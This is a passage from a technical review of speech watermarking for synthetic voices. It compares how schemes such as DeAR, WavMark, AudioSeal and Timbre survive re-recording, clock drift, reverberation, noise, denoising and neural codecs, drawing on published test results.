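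These results are good evidence that training on simulated damage can prepare a network for real playback, and they suggest that it also helps a little with damage that wasn't simulated. DeAR read 95% of bits after MP3 compression at 64 kilobits per second, even though it wasn't trained on MP3 compression. Liu and colleagues also trained an enhanced version on compression and other digital processing, and it read more than 99.9%. After re-recording, the enhanced version's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original's at every distance.

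### How the test found the start of the message

DeAR's simulation does not include clock drift or an unknown starting point. Conversion to analog and back misaligns the recordings, so Liu and colleagues tried shifting each one by various amounts between 3,000 and 8,000 samples (0.07 to 0.18 seconds). They compared the decoded bits with the correct message at each shift and kept the shift with the highest accuracy.

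An investigator can't choose the best of several alignment attempts without already knowing the message, so the published accuracy is for a detector that someone has already aligned. Choosing the best attempt also raises the score of a detector whose output is random. That effect was probably small here, since a third watermark in the test, by Su and colleagues, scored only 56% with the same procedure.

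A blind detector would need some other way to recognise the right position. One option is to reserve part of the message for a known pattern, as WavMark does. Suppose 32 of DeAR's 100 bits formed such a pattern, leaving 68 for an identifier, and the detector accepted up to three errors in the pattern. Random bits would match about once in 780,000 tries, so testing 5,000 positions would give a false match less than 1% of the time. At one metre, the detector would recognise the pattern in about 80% of marked clips if bit errors were independent.

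But a bystander can start recording at any moment, not just within a window of a tenth of a second. Testing every starting position in an 11-second message would take 500,000 tries, enough to produce a false match nearly half the time. To avoid this, the designer would need a longer pattern or a detector that still works when the positions it tests are farther apart.

Another obstacle is that DeAR needs audio of a fixed length, as Gan, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SyncGuard*. In the tested version, a three-second clip of "Please make the transfer before noon" is too short to hold a watermark message.

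Clock drift may be less of a problem. At 100 ppm, an 11-second recording drifts by 50 samples, about four and a half cycles of a 4 kHz tone, so no single shift can align both ends exactly. DeAR still recovered 98.57% of its bits when the iPhone recorded on its own clock. However, Liu and colleagues do not report how far that clock differed from the player's, and they tested only one phone.

Gan and colleagues also tested DeAR on speech from audiobooks. It read 99.8% of bits after they deleted one sample in every 100. If the remaining samples were joined without gaps, this shortened the speech by 1%, more than 30 times the change caused by a clock drift of 300 ppm. But DeAR read only 53% to 56% of bits after a 10% change in duration, and 80% after they cut out a tenth of the clip. Cuts and changes in where a clip starts therefore seem to be a greater threat to DeAR than ordinary clock drift.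 These tests were digital, so they provide little evidence of how well DeAR's watermark survives when speech is played aloud and re-recorded in a room.

### Networks that do not need exact alignment

Some of the DeAR team later wrote in *Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking* that neural schemes built for fixed-length clips handle time shifts poorly. SyncGuard avoids this problem much as their timbre watermark does, by repeating the message throughout the speech. SyncGuard expands the message to the size of one short spectrogram frame and combines it with every frame, so any reasonably long part of the speech contains all the bits.

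Gan and colleagues hid a one-second mark in a three-second clip and moved the detector along in steps of 0.05 seconds. The detector read the message correctly when it was up to half a second from the mark's true position. That is about as much error as a one-second mark can tolerate, and it reduces the search for the mark to a few dozen tries. SyncGuard also read every bit after the researchers removed 85% of a marked clip.

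Gan and colleagues trained SyncGuard on changes in both duration and pitch, and it read at least 97% of bits after the duration changed by up to 20%. When pitch changes were left out of training, accuracy after a 10% change in pitch fell from almost 100% to about 60%. Clock drift alters duration and pitch together, but by far less than any of these tests did. SyncGuard's distortion layer had no room responses, and Gan and colleagues did not play the speech aloud. DeAR was trained with room responses and tested on re-recorded audio, but it was not trained on changes in duration and pitch.

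Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DRAW*, tried to combine the two. Their embedder hides a synchronisation code with the message, and a separate network reads each. To simulate re-recording, they replaced formulas like DeAR's with a network trained in advance to imitate background noise and reverberation. Such a network could in principle learn effects that a filter cannot reproduce, such as the distortion of an overloaded loudspeaker, but only from examples that contain them.

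Li and colleagues report that DRAW withstood loss of synchronisation and replay better than earlier schemes. In SyncGuard's digital speech tests, DRAW read 95% to 99% of bits correctly after a 10% change in duration, while DeAR's accuracy was close to chance. DRAW read 90% correctly when a tenth of the clip was missing and 79% when a fifth was missing. Gan and colleagues attribute such failures to damage to the synchronisation code, on which conventional schemes also depend.

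### Speech through the air by design

A year after DeAR's release, engineers at ByteDance trained a network for speech that people would deliberately play to a phone (Qu, Yin and colleagues, 2023, *AudioQR*). They wanted blind and partially sighted people to receive the contents of a QR code through sound, for instance from a loudspeaker on a café counter. They trained the network with recorded speech, impulse responses from places such as offices and shopping centres, everyday noises, background music and random noise. Each kind of damage had its own probability, so the training covered many combinations.

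This covers more of an ordinary room's effects than DeAR's simulation, although it also leaves out clock drift. The café's task is easier than an investigator's in one respect, because the café can repeat the announcement or turn up the volume if a phone fails to read it, while the investigator has only the existing recording.

Training on simulated acoustics can also serve the opposite aim of rejecting speech played from a recording. In *Ultrasound Watermark*, Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) mark the speech of genuine callers. The caller's phone emits ultrasound, measures its reflections from the moving mouth, and uses them to create a watermark in the outgoing speech. During training, they exposed the marked speech to compression, echo and reverberation, but trained the detector to reject replayed or synthetic speech that did not match a live speaker's mouth movements.

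### Whether simulation is necessary or sufficient

In *AWARE*, Pavlović, Stanarević and colleagues (2025) reject training against simulated damage. They argue that nobody can simulate every possible change, and that networks adapt too closely to the changes they were trained on, especially when real damage combines several of them. Their detector is a small network with fixed random weights. For each clip, the embedder adjusts frequencies between 1 and 4 kHz over 500 rounds so that the detector outputs the right message. No adjustment may exceed about half the original magnitude at that frequency and moment.

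The detector has two filters for each bit, one for a 1 and one for a 0. It averages each filter's output over the whole clip and picks the bit value with the larger average, so neither the starting point nor the order of the frames matters much.

Pavlović and colleagues tested AWARE on 2,000 speech clips of about five seconds. They simulated re-recording with measured room responses, a filter from 50 Hz to 8 kHz and noise at 50 dB. AWARE misread 2.4% of bits, but its detector missed the watermark in 11% of clips. A version with 20 separate bits per second misread 2.9% of bits and missed the watermark in 58% of clips. Replacing the averaging filters with a conventional output layer raised the bit error rate from about 2% to 40%.

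This is evidence that a suitable detector can cope with simulated rooms without training on them. It is weaker evidence about real rooms, because the noise had less than a three-hundredth of the energy of the noise in DeAR's training and the simulation had no clock drift. The comparison also did not include DeAR or any other network trained on re-recording. It did include AudioSeal and WavMark, which had error rates of exactly 50% and missed every clip. Lee and colleagues had found that simulated reverberation barely affected either one, so the result may depend on details of the simulation or of how the team scored failed readings.

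AWARE's other results also show a benefit from training. After compression with a neural codec, AudioSeal misread 9% of bits and AWARE 18%, which Pavlović and colleagues attribute to AudioSeal's training on that kind of damage. But training does not guarantee that a watermark will survive. *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* compared four neural schemes and found that neural codecs were the hardest test, even for schemes trained on them.

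*Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) gives a better idea of how far simulated rooms can prepare a network for real ones, although it tested programs that look for traces of synthesis in speech rather than for a watermark. It reported equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings flagged as fake. The rate was 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on speech that had actually been played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. Training with impulse responses reduced these rates to 2.2% and 11.1%.

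The impulse responses came from the same collection as the re-recorded test speech, so the training reflected the test conditions unusually well. Even so, re-recording multiplied the error rate by five. A watermark detector may benefit more from such training because the signal it detects is designed to survive distortion.

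## The case against relying on watermarks after re-recording

Wen and colleagues make the strongest case against relying on watermarks after re-recording. They tested nine published schemes, including AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre, by playing watermarked speech aloud and trying to read the watermarks from the new recordings. They could not recover a usable message from any of the nine when they recorded five metres from the loudspeaker.

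### The playback test

Wen and colleagues tested nine schemes with public source code. Five use neural networks (Timbre, WavMark, AudioSeal, SilentCipher and RobustDNN) and four use conventional signal processing (Patchwork, FSVC, Norm-Space and audiowmark). For each scheme, they re-recorded five watermarked clips from LJ Speech, a public collection of one woman reading aloud. Their default set-up used laptop hardware at three distances. At half a metre, they also tried an external microphone and an external loudspeaker.

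| Scheme | 0.5 m, default | 0.5 m, external microphone | 0.5 m, external loudspeaker | 2.5 m, default | 5 m, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.0% | 64.0% |
| WavMark | 97.5% | 98.8% | 100% | 56.3% | 43.8% |
| Patchwork | 77.5% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 67.5% | 63.8% |
| RobustDNN | 72.3% | 63.0% | 72.5% | 61.3% | 59.5% |
| AudioSeal | 63.8% | 42.5% | 53.8% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
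| FSVC | 55.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% | 62.5% | 48.8% |
| SilentCipher | 53.0% | 62.0% | 48.0% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Norm-Space | 52.5% | 47.5% | 51.3% | 53.8% | 51.3% |
| audiowmark | 50.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The table gives bit accuracy, the share of watermark bits read correctly, which would be about 50% for random guessing. At half a metre, only Timbre and WavMark kept nearly all their bits, and five of the other schemes scored close to 50%. At 2.5 metres, WavMark failed as well. Timbre's accuracy was still 88% at that distance but only 64% at five metres, where the direct sound has about a hundredth of the energy it has at half a metre.

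Patchwork is a borderline case. Wen and colleagues list it in their summary table as surviving at half a metre, but in the text they name only Timbre and WavMark. On the project's website they set the threshold for success at 80%, just above Patchwork's 77.5%. That score is still far better than chance. Most of the scores are multiples of 1.25%, which fits five 16-bit messages, or 80 bits, per scheme. Patchwork would then have read 62 of the 80 bits correctly, and random guessing would do that well less than once in a million tries.

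RobustDNN's 72% is less impressive. It scored 63% in a digital test even after the team had deleted 97% of the clip, so guessing alone seems to score about 60%. If so, none of its message survived at 2.5 metres.

### Unforeseen damage and marks already released

Wen and colleagues argue that watermarks fail when they meet kinds of damage their designers did not plan for. Across their whole study, they tried 22 kinds of distortion in 109 configurations, and no scheme withstood all of them. Software tests can also understate the damage from re-recording. The team read 92% of FSVC's bits after applying room responses digitally, but only 55% after playing the clips aloud and re-recording them at half a metre.

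Watermarks can sometimes survive distortions they were not trained on, however. WavMark and Timbre were not trained on room responses, yet both survived re-recording at half a metre. A designer could hardly have predicted this from the training, because AudioSeal's distortion layer included an echo, as WavMark's did, but its message was unreadable at the same distance.

Wen and colleagues also argue that nobody can repair a watermark after releasing the audio. A phone maker can fix flawed software with an update, but a company that improves its embedder can't replace the old mark in copies that other people already hold.

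This is only partly true, since the company can still replace the detector. For example, Lee and colleagues suggested that Redwing's detector could try starting points within a frame, which would also work on speech marked earlier. But a better detector helps only if the recording still contains enough of the mark, and it can't recover a mark held in frequencies that the loudspeaker never reproduced.

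Both arguments are strongest for protecting intellectual property, the use Wen and colleagues have in mind. A song can circulate for decades with the mark it had on release, and a pirate trying to remove it needs only one method that works. Most scammers, by contrast, generate a new clip for each victim, so when a speech generator adopts a better watermark, every clip it makes from then on is protected. A relative who records a suspicious voice message also isn't trying to damage the mark.

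A scammer needs only two ordinary devices to play speech aloud and re-record it, and doesn't need to know how the watermark works. If most watermarks disappear when speech is re-recorded from half a metre away, a scammer could remove one this way without trying to.

### How much five clips can establish

Five clips per scheme is a small sample, even though the clips carry 80 bits in total, because the 16 bits in each clip share the same background noise and alignment. If the detector starts reading in the wrong place, all 16 bits in that clip become guesses.

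Counting clips is safer. A scheme that worked 45% of the time would fail five times in a row in about 1 test out of 20, so five failures do not prove that a mark is useless at that distance. Five successes are equally weak evidence that it is reliable. Timbre's result at half a metre is firmer, because the detector read every bit in 15 recordings made with three combinations of devices. A scheme that worked less than about 82% of the time would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of doing that.

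The tested distances also leave a gap between 0.5 metres, where WavMark was nearly perfect, and 2.5 metres, where it was close to chance. A phone on a meeting table is usually somewhere in that range.

The same two schemes survived at half a metre whichever microphone or loudspeaker Wen and colleagues used, but this is weak evidence that the choice of device doesn't matter. Their website gives results for the external devices only at half a metre, where Timbre and WavMark had almost no errors and five other schemes had lost almost the whole message, so a better or worse microphone could hardly have changed those results. Patchwork's result could have improved or worsened, and it lost seven of its 80 bits with the external microphone. Earlier tests by Steinebach and colleagues and by DeAR's developers also found that the recording device can matter.

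The playback test may also be too pessimistic about AudioSeal for someone who wants to know only whether a voice is synthetic, not which customer generated it. The published scores are for AudioSeal's message, and the detector could still find a mark in a recording that had lost the message. This may help explain why, in digital tests, Lee and colleagues detected the mark in every clip after simulated reverberation, while Wen and colleagues read only 56% of the message's bits after applying room responses.

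### Schemes designed for playback through air

The designers of the nine schemes mainly had other kinds of damage in mind. Wen and colleagues did not test DeAR or any of the systems built for second-screen apps.

A rough comparison with DeAR is possible because both teams tested a patchwork watermark. At 50 centimetres, Liu and colleagues read 75% of its bits and Wen and colleagues read 77.5%, although Liu and colleagues used music and the two teams may have tested different versions. Liu and colleagues read 93% of DeAR's bits in the same test, so DeAR would probably have been among the watermarks that survived at half a metre, along with Timbre and WavMark, provided that someone aligned its detector first. These figures don't show how it would have done at 2.5 metres, because Liu and colleagues tested only up to one metre.

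Tai and Mansour reported almost perfect detection beyond six metres, farther than the distance at which all nine schemes failed. If that holds up, the failures were due to the design of those nine schemes rather than to room acoustics. But Tai and Mansour gave no detection rate, and detecting a watermark is easier than reading 16 bits from it correctly.

The sceptics have a stronger case about the speech that circulates now, because developers who mark synthetic speech mostly use neural schemes trained to withstand digital damage, as were several of the schemes that failed. Wen and colleagues did not test Resemble AI's PerTh or Google's SynthID, so their results neither support nor contradict what those companies say about their marks.

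### Tests over telephone lines

Most other tests from 2025 and 2026, including most of those for telephone calls, simulate the channel in software. The telephone tests are still relevant because many scam victims hear a cloned voice only after a phone network has compressed it, and any re-recording starts from that compressed version.

Pindrop, a company that sells deepfake detection, argues that watermarks would be a good start for call centres but not a solution. It says that the damage from rooms and phone lines makes a mark more vulnerable to attack, and that it would be difficult to make every deepfake carry one. The second problem would remain even if every mark survived re-recording. Pindrop has a commercial interest in other ways of detecting fakes, but it has also worked on watermarks, and presented an improved spread-spectrum watermark for speech at the Interspeech conference in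 2024.

Liu and Cernak (2026), in *StreamMark*, tested several watermarks on 500 speech recordings compressed with Opus, a codec common in internet calls. Timbre kept 99% of its bits, a Patchwork scheme 85% and AudioSeal 57%. The three ranked in the same order in the playback test at half a metre, and AudioSeal's accuracy was close to chance in both tests. But Liu and Cernak trained their own versions of the neural schemes on one collection of speech, so Meta's released version of AudioSeal might behave differently.

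Liu and Cernak's own watermark, StreamMark, also kept 99% of its bits. Unusually, it goes into genuine speech and is meant to break if someone changes the speaker's voice or words. After voice conversion, speech editing or imitation by a speech generator, the detector read only about half the bits correctly, as intended. After an effect that imitated the sound of a telephone, it read 98%. Losing this watermark by accident does more harm than losing one in synthetic speech, because a genuine recording would look fake if playing it aloud destroyed the mark. Liu and Cernak did not test playback through air.

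In *CallShield*, Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) describe a system that marks a genuine caller's speech so that the receiving phone can check who is calling. It hides one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech, or 25 bits per second, at the 8 kHz sampling rate of ordinary telephony. They tested it on recorded telephone conversations, adding noise, echo, filtering and delays in software.

At the default strength and without distortion, the detector read 92% of bits correctly but recovered only 67% of 16-bit messages in full. When white noise covered 80% of the message, it read 76% of bits correctly and recovered no complete messages.

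If errors fell independently, a bit accuracy of 92% would leave only 26% of 16-bit messages intact. The measured figure is 67%, so errors must cluster, with most messages having none and a few having many. Rabhi and colleagues traced many of their failures to silence, long low-pitched vowels and steady background tones, which do little to mask a watermark. If errors cluster in the same way after playback through air, whole messages will survive more often than bit accuracy suggests, but error correction, which works best on a few scattered errors, will not recover the messages in the worst clips.

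Rabhi and colleagues then surrounded the message with a 15-bit synchronisation pattern and an error-correcting code. For the longest messages, the code expands 128 bits to 511 and can repair up to 55 errors. In a test with 32-bit messages and no distortion, the results were:

| Protection | Messages received correctly at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Synchronisation pattern | 68.5% |
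| Synchronisation pattern and error correction | 98% |

A complete check takes four messages between the two phones. On clean speech, it succeeded 86% of the time at the first attempt and 99.2% when the phones could repeat a failed message with a stronger mark. The exchange lasted about a minute. An investigator with a saved recording can't ask for a repeat, so 86% is the better guide, and that test didn't involve playing the speech through a loudspeaker in a room.

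The shortest message, a start signal of about eight bits, is more encouraging for brief clips. Error correction and synchronisation increase it to 46 bits, which take up 1.8 seconds of speech. The receiving phone detected it more than 90% of the time under moderate distortion, but less than 70% of the time when a filter suppressed the middle frequencies. A signal of that length would fit into "Please make the transfer before noon". Eight bits have only 256 possible values, which is enough to identify the company behind a speech generator but not an individual customer.

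Hao and colleagues, including Yizhu Wen, the first author of the sceptical study, tested an ultrasound-based watermark for genuine callers in conditions closer to those of real telephone calls. They recorded speech from 22 people on eight smartphones in four environments and included live internet calls. Accuracy was about 97% across the environments and lower under heavy compression. However, the caller's phone adds the mark after its microphone has picked up the voice, so the mark goes through the call but never through a loudspeaker or a room. The detector also only has to accept or reject the caller, which is easier than reading an identifier.

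## Which part of re-recording breaks speech watermarks

Playing speech aloud and recording it again changes its volume, timing and acoustics at once. Wen and colleagues showed that most watermarks fail this test, but they did not show which change is responsible. The cause matters because Xiang and Huang offer remedies only for volume and timing. Tests that apply one change at a time give some clues.

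### Digital damage compared with playback

Wen and colleagues also tested their nine schemes against 12 kinds of digital damage. They count a scheme as surviving if the detector reads more than 80% of the bits. Three of the 12 tests, at their milder settings, resemble parts of re-recording.

| Scheme | Survived noise | Survived time stretching | Survived a simulated room | Bits read after playback at 0.5 m |
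|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| WavMark | Yes | Yes | Yes | 97.5% |
| Patchwork | Yes | Yes | No | 77.5% |
| RobustDNN | Yes | No | No | 72.3% |
| AudioSeal | Yes | No | No | 63.8% |
| FSVC | Yes | No | No | 55.0% |
| SilentCipher | No | No | No | 53.0% |
| Norm-Space | Yes | No | No | 52.5% |
| audiowmark | No | No | Yes | 50.0% |

In their summary, Wen and colleagues report that Timbre, WavMark and Patchwork survived playback at half a metre. The same three survived time stretching. The simulated room predicted the playback results less well than time stretching did. Patchwork failed in the simulation, and audiowmark passed it but lost its whole message in the real room.

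Nine schemes are too few to prove much. Two random lists of three schemes out of nine would match once in 84 tries, but three of the 12 digital tests had exactly three survivors, so a match had more than one chance to occur. The match also depends on Patchwork, which scored 77.5%, below the 80% threshold. Without Patchwork, time stretching and the simulated room predict playback equally well, with one wrong prediction each.

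The stretching test also differs from clock drift, which changes a recording's duration and pitch by a tiny amount. Wen and colleagues changed the duration by up to half and kept the pitch the same. They think the three schemes survived because each repeats its pattern throughout the audio. If so, the test mostly measures how well a detector can find a watermark that has shifted in time.

Only Timbre and WavMark passed all three digital tests, and only they kept nearly all their bits after playback. A mark may therefore need to withstand noise, misalignment and reverberation together. This is a hypothesis, since it is easy to find tests that match a result already known. The summary may also be wrong to list FSVC as failing in the simulated room, because the team reports elsewhere that it kept 92% of its bits there. If FSVC did pass, it failed only the stretching test of the three, which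 would add to the suspicion that timing is the cause.

### Volume

Current watermarks mostly survive volume changes without Xiang and Huang's remedy. In *NeuMark*, Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) raised and lowered the volume by 10% and still read every bit from AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre. In *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow*, O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) left volume changes out of their results because they had so little effect.

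A larger reduction in volume can make a watermark's message harder to read. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger, 2026) tested a cut to a tenth of the original amplitude, which matches the drop in direct sound between half a metre and five metres from a loudspeaker. After the cut, 99% of WavMark's messages could still be read in full, but only 35% of AudioSeal's, although AudioSeal's detector found 87% of its marks. An investigator can correct for this by amplifying the recording before running the detector, but this also amplifies any noise, so it doesn't replace a strong mark.

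A loudspeaker or microphone with reversed connections multiplies the signal by −1, a change called polarity inversion. Listeners rarely notice it, but *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* lists it among the changes that seriously affect certain neural schemes. Xiang and Huang had no errors when they inverted the signal, because their method adds up absolute values. A detector for a learned watermark could check both the recording and an inverted copy.

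### Timing

At 16 kHz, a clock difference of 100 ppm shifts the recording by 16,000 × 0.0001 = 1.6 samples over a one-second watermark. If the detector aligns the middle of the watermark, the error at either end is 0.8 samples. The starting point is much more uncertain, because each second of the recording contains 16,000 possible positions.

For short watermarks, finding the start therefore matters more than correcting the scale. This was also true in Xiang and Huang's cable test, where finding the start removed nearly all the errors.

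Rescaling would also be hard to do accurately on a short clip. If Xiang and Huang's two synchronisation codes are one second apart at 16 kHz, misplacing one by a single sample changes the estimate by 62.5 ppm. Misplacing both by one sample in opposite directions changes it by 125 ppm, more than the drift the detector has to correct. The method works better over a longer recording, where drift builds up and a one-sample mistake matters less.

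Several teams have tested learned marks with much larger changes of speed. O'Reilly and colleagues tested their own scheme (MaskMark), three familiar schemes, and Collaborative, which builds the mark into a vocoder, on 200 five-second segments of speech from 20 people. The table gives the share of marked clips detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked clips.

| Change to the audio | Timbre | WavMark | AudioSeal | MaskMark | Collaborative |
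|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed changed by up to 5% | 27% | 0% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Duration changed by up to 5%, pitch kept | 100% | 44% | 35% | 100% | 74% |
| Pitch changed by up to a semitone | 17% | 0% | 4% | 100% | 71% |
| Simulated reverberation | 100% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 83% |
| Noise at 20 dB | 100% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Opus compression at 24 kbps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
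| Neural codec at 2.2 kbps | 6% | 0% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Noise at 20 dB, then a denoiser | 4% | 0% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

Playing audio too fast shortens it and raises its pitch, and the first three rows separate these two effects. Timbre survived a change in duration but not a change in pitch, so the frequency shift breaks it. Both changes weakened WavMark and AudioSeal. MaskMark survived all three tests, so a learned mark can tolerate changes in speed without a synchronisation code.

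Timbre's weakness to speed changes should not matter for ordinary clock drift. Its detector divides the spectrum into bands about 21.5 Hz apart. A 5% speed change moves a 4 kHz tone by 200 Hz, or about nine bands, and a 1% change moves it by about two. Drift of 100 ppm moves it by 0.4 Hz, about a fiftieth of a band. Wu and colleagues tested speed changes of up to 20%, and the detectors for WavMark, AudioSeal and Timbre read only 49% to 52% of the bits correctly. Such changes are a fair test of deliberate tampering, but a 20% change is 2,000 times the drift in this example.

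### What synchronisation would cost a learned mark

One way to synchronise is to embed a known pattern, as WavMark does. The released version uses 16 of its 32 bits of capacity for this pattern.

The search also takes computing time. At 20 positions per second, a one-minute recording requires 1,200 runs of WavMark's network. Wen and colleagues describe this as slow, brute-force detection. An investigator with one recording can wait for the result, but this may be too slow for a platform that checks every upload. Trying seven possible clock rates at each position would take 8,400 runs.

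Each extra try adds another chance of a false match. Suppose a damaged mark has 10% of its bits wrong, the errors are independent, and unmarked audio produces random bits. For a one-minute recording and 1,200 tries, the options compare as follows.

| Pattern | Wrong bits allowed | Marks found | False matches expected | Bits left out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0 | 19% | 0.02 | 16 |
| 16 bits | 2 | 79% | 2.5 | 16 |
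| 31 bits, as in Xiang and Huang's scheme | 5 | 92% | 0.12 | 1 |

A strict match misses most damaged marks, while a looser match on the same 16 bits produces false matches every minute. The longer code solves both problems but leaves almost no room for a message in that second of audio. Doubling the search, for example by trying both polarities, requires about one more pattern bit to keep false matches equally rare.

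Brulec and colleagues count WavMark as detected only if all 16 pattern bits match exactly. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a strict rule can miss marked clips even when most of the bits are readable. After they compressed the audio with a neural codec called DAC, they still read 91% of WavMark's bits, but the detection score was 0.55, where guessing gives 0.50. If there were no false alarms, that score means the detector found about one marked clip in ten. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) assumed that the detector knew where each message began, and compared all 32 bits with the correct ones. That procedure found 99% of WavMark's marks after compression with DAC.

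Repeating the message in every frame avoids the search but limits the payload. Timbre's original version carries 10 bits per clip, enough for 1,024 messages. Because the message repeats, Wen and colleagues could cut away almost 90% of a clip before Timbre's accuracy fell sharply.

### Reverberation

Xiang and Huang's scheme stores each bit in three groups, which each last 11.6 milliseconds at 44.1 kHz, or about 35 milliseconds in total. Reverberation lasts much longer. In the simulated room that Lee and colleagues used to test Redwing, it took 0.6 seconds to fade by 60 dB. At that rate, it fades by only 3.5 dB in 35 milliseconds and still has 45% of its energy, so sound from one bit spills into the next.

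Take three groups with energies of 10.69, 7.45 and 5.35, in that order. They hold a 1, because the upper gap of 3.24 is larger than the lower gap of 2.10. Suppose reflections carry a quarter of each group's energy into the next group. The recorded energies become 10.69, 10.12 and 7.21, and the gaps 0.57 and 2.91. The lower gap is now larger, so the detector reads a 0. Turning up the playback would not help, because the reflections would become louder by the same factor. (Real reflections can also cancel part of the sound, so they don't simply add up like this.)

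Longer groups would reduce the overlap but take up more speech. If each group lasted 0.1 seconds, a bit would take 0.3 seconds and a 32-bit message 9.6 seconds.

Xiang and Huang's own results provide some support. Their StirMark attacks on the march recording included two artificial echoes. The detector made no errors with the echo period set to 10, but misread 13% of the bits with it set to 50. The paper doesn't give the unit. If it is milliseconds, the first echo arrives within about one group and the second arrives after all three have ended, which fits the explanation. If it is samples, the longer delay is only about one millisecond, too short to mix the groups. The errors might then come from the echo cancelling frequencies around 441 Hz, just above the band that holds the mark.

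With an error rate of 13% and independent errors, the detector would still recognise about 79% of the synchronisation codes, because it accepts up to five wrong bits out of 31. Only about 1% of the 32-bit messages would arrive intact. In such a room, the old method of finding the mark could still work, but the message would need stronger error correction.

Comparing neighbouring passages can work despite reverberation, at least at some distances from the loudspeaker. The 2022 scheme by He, Liu and colleagues uses only 40 milliseconds of audio per bit and still worked after re-recording, though the recorder may have been close to the loudspeaker.

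Simulated reverberation does much less damage to most learned marks. O'Reilly and colleagues detected at least 83% of marks from every scheme. Juvela, using impulse responses from the same collection, detected 82% of AudioSeal's marks and all of WavMark's, again with known positions for WavMark. Reverberation can still harm learned marks, though. *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* also lists it among the distortions that seriously affect certain methods, and DeAR lost about a quarter of its bits when its developers left room responses out of its training.

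### Noise and the loudspeaker

If simulated rooms leave most of WavMark's marks readable, noise is a good candidate for why its accuracy fell to 56% at 2.5 metres. Direct sound is 14 dB weaker at 2.5 metres than at half a metre, while the room's background noise stays about the same. A recording with a signal-to-noise ratio of 34 dB at half a metre would therefore have a ratio of 20 dB at 2.5 metres. At 20 dB, O'Reilly and colleagues detected 4% of WavMark's marks, and Brulec and colleagues detected 7%.

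Timbre's results fit the same explanation. O'Reilly and colleagues detected all its marks at 20 dB, 85% at 10 dB and none at 0 dB. In Wen and colleagues' playback test, its accuracy also fell more slowly with distance than WavMark's. But Wen and colleagues don't report the room's noise level, so the match is only qualitative.

Xiang and Huang's scheme handled added noise better than WavMark, with no errors on the march recording at 8 dB. Its mark is also much stronger relative to the audio.

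AudioSeal's failure is harder to explain. It kept 85% of its marks in O'Reilly and colleagues' noisiest test and 96% under simulated reverberation, yet it failed after playback at half a metre. The message was lost, and the detector's confidence that a mark was present was also low. Wen and colleagues measured an average of 0.07% with the default devices and at most 4.4% at any distance. WavMark's figure was 100% at half a metre and zero at 2.5 metres.

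The choice of threshold may explain part of this, as with AudioSeal's conflicting results on speed. O'Reilly and colleagues set a new threshold for each kind of damage, whereas Brulec and colleagues used AudioSeal's own fixed decision rule and detected only 52% of its watermarks with white noise at 20 dB. An investigator could choose a threshold by recording unmarked speech in the same room and running the detector on it, but that would help only if marked speech still scores higher.

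The loudspeaker may also be responsible, because laptop loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies poorly and AudioSeal's message depends on them. When Brulec and colleagues removed everything below 1.5 kHz, as AudioSeal's developers had done, they recovered only 0.5% of its messages in full. Losing only the frequencies below 500 Hz would not be enough, since removing them had no effect on AudioSeal's detection in tests by O'Reilly and colleagues or by Juvela. Using an external loudspeaker didn't help in Wen and colleagues' test.

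The combination of several changes may also damage the watermark. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that re-recording is likely to add reverberation, noise and filtering at once, which may be harder to withstand than any one of them. Most of the digital tests apply one change to an otherwise clean file.

### Noise suppression and neural codecs

Software that suppresses noise or compresses speech can remove the watermark even from perfectly aligned audio, so synchronisation and volume correction do not protect against it.

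O'Reilly and colleagues added noise at 20 dB, as in a moderately noisy recording, and then ran a neural denoiser. Timbre, AudioSeal and MaskMark were still fully detectable after the noise alone. After denoising, the detection rate for every scheme was 4% or less, yet the speech scored 4.75 out of 5 in software that predicts listeners' ratings. Their denoiser generates new, clean speech, so a phone that only turns down steady background noise may do less damage.

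*CRAW* reports tests with two other denoisers and much louder noise, at 0 and 5 dB. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of watermarks found with the share of detections that are correct. AudioSeal scored at most 0.08 and Timbre at most 0.44. AWARE, whose designers avoided training it on simulated damage, scored 0.61 to 0.86.

Conventional compression causes far fewer problems. O'Reilly and colleagues detected every mark from four of their five schemes after Opus compression at 24 kilobits per second, and Juvela detected every AudioSeal and WavMark mark after Opus compression at 32. Neural codecs remove most marks because they discard details that listeners won't miss. Juvela tested several of these codecs and trained a new mark to withstand two of the most efficient, Mimi and SNAC.

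| Change to the audio | AudioSeal | WavMark, positions known | Juvela's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC, 8 kbps | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 63% | 1% | 98% |
| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kbps | 2% | 2% | 63% |
| NanoCodec, 1.9 kbps | 1% | 0% | 77% |
| Mimi, 1.1 kbps | 1% | 0% | 84% |
| SNAC, 1 kbps | 1% | 1% | 80% |
| Simulated reverberation | 82% | 100% | 25% |

These are detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, so a score of 1% is no better than chance. AudioSeal and WavMark score at or near that level for the four most efficient codecs. Juvela's mark, which carries no message, survives all six codecs much better but does badly in a simulated room. The version trained without any codec detected only 13% of marks there, so codec training did not cause the weakness. Juvela did not train any version on room responses.

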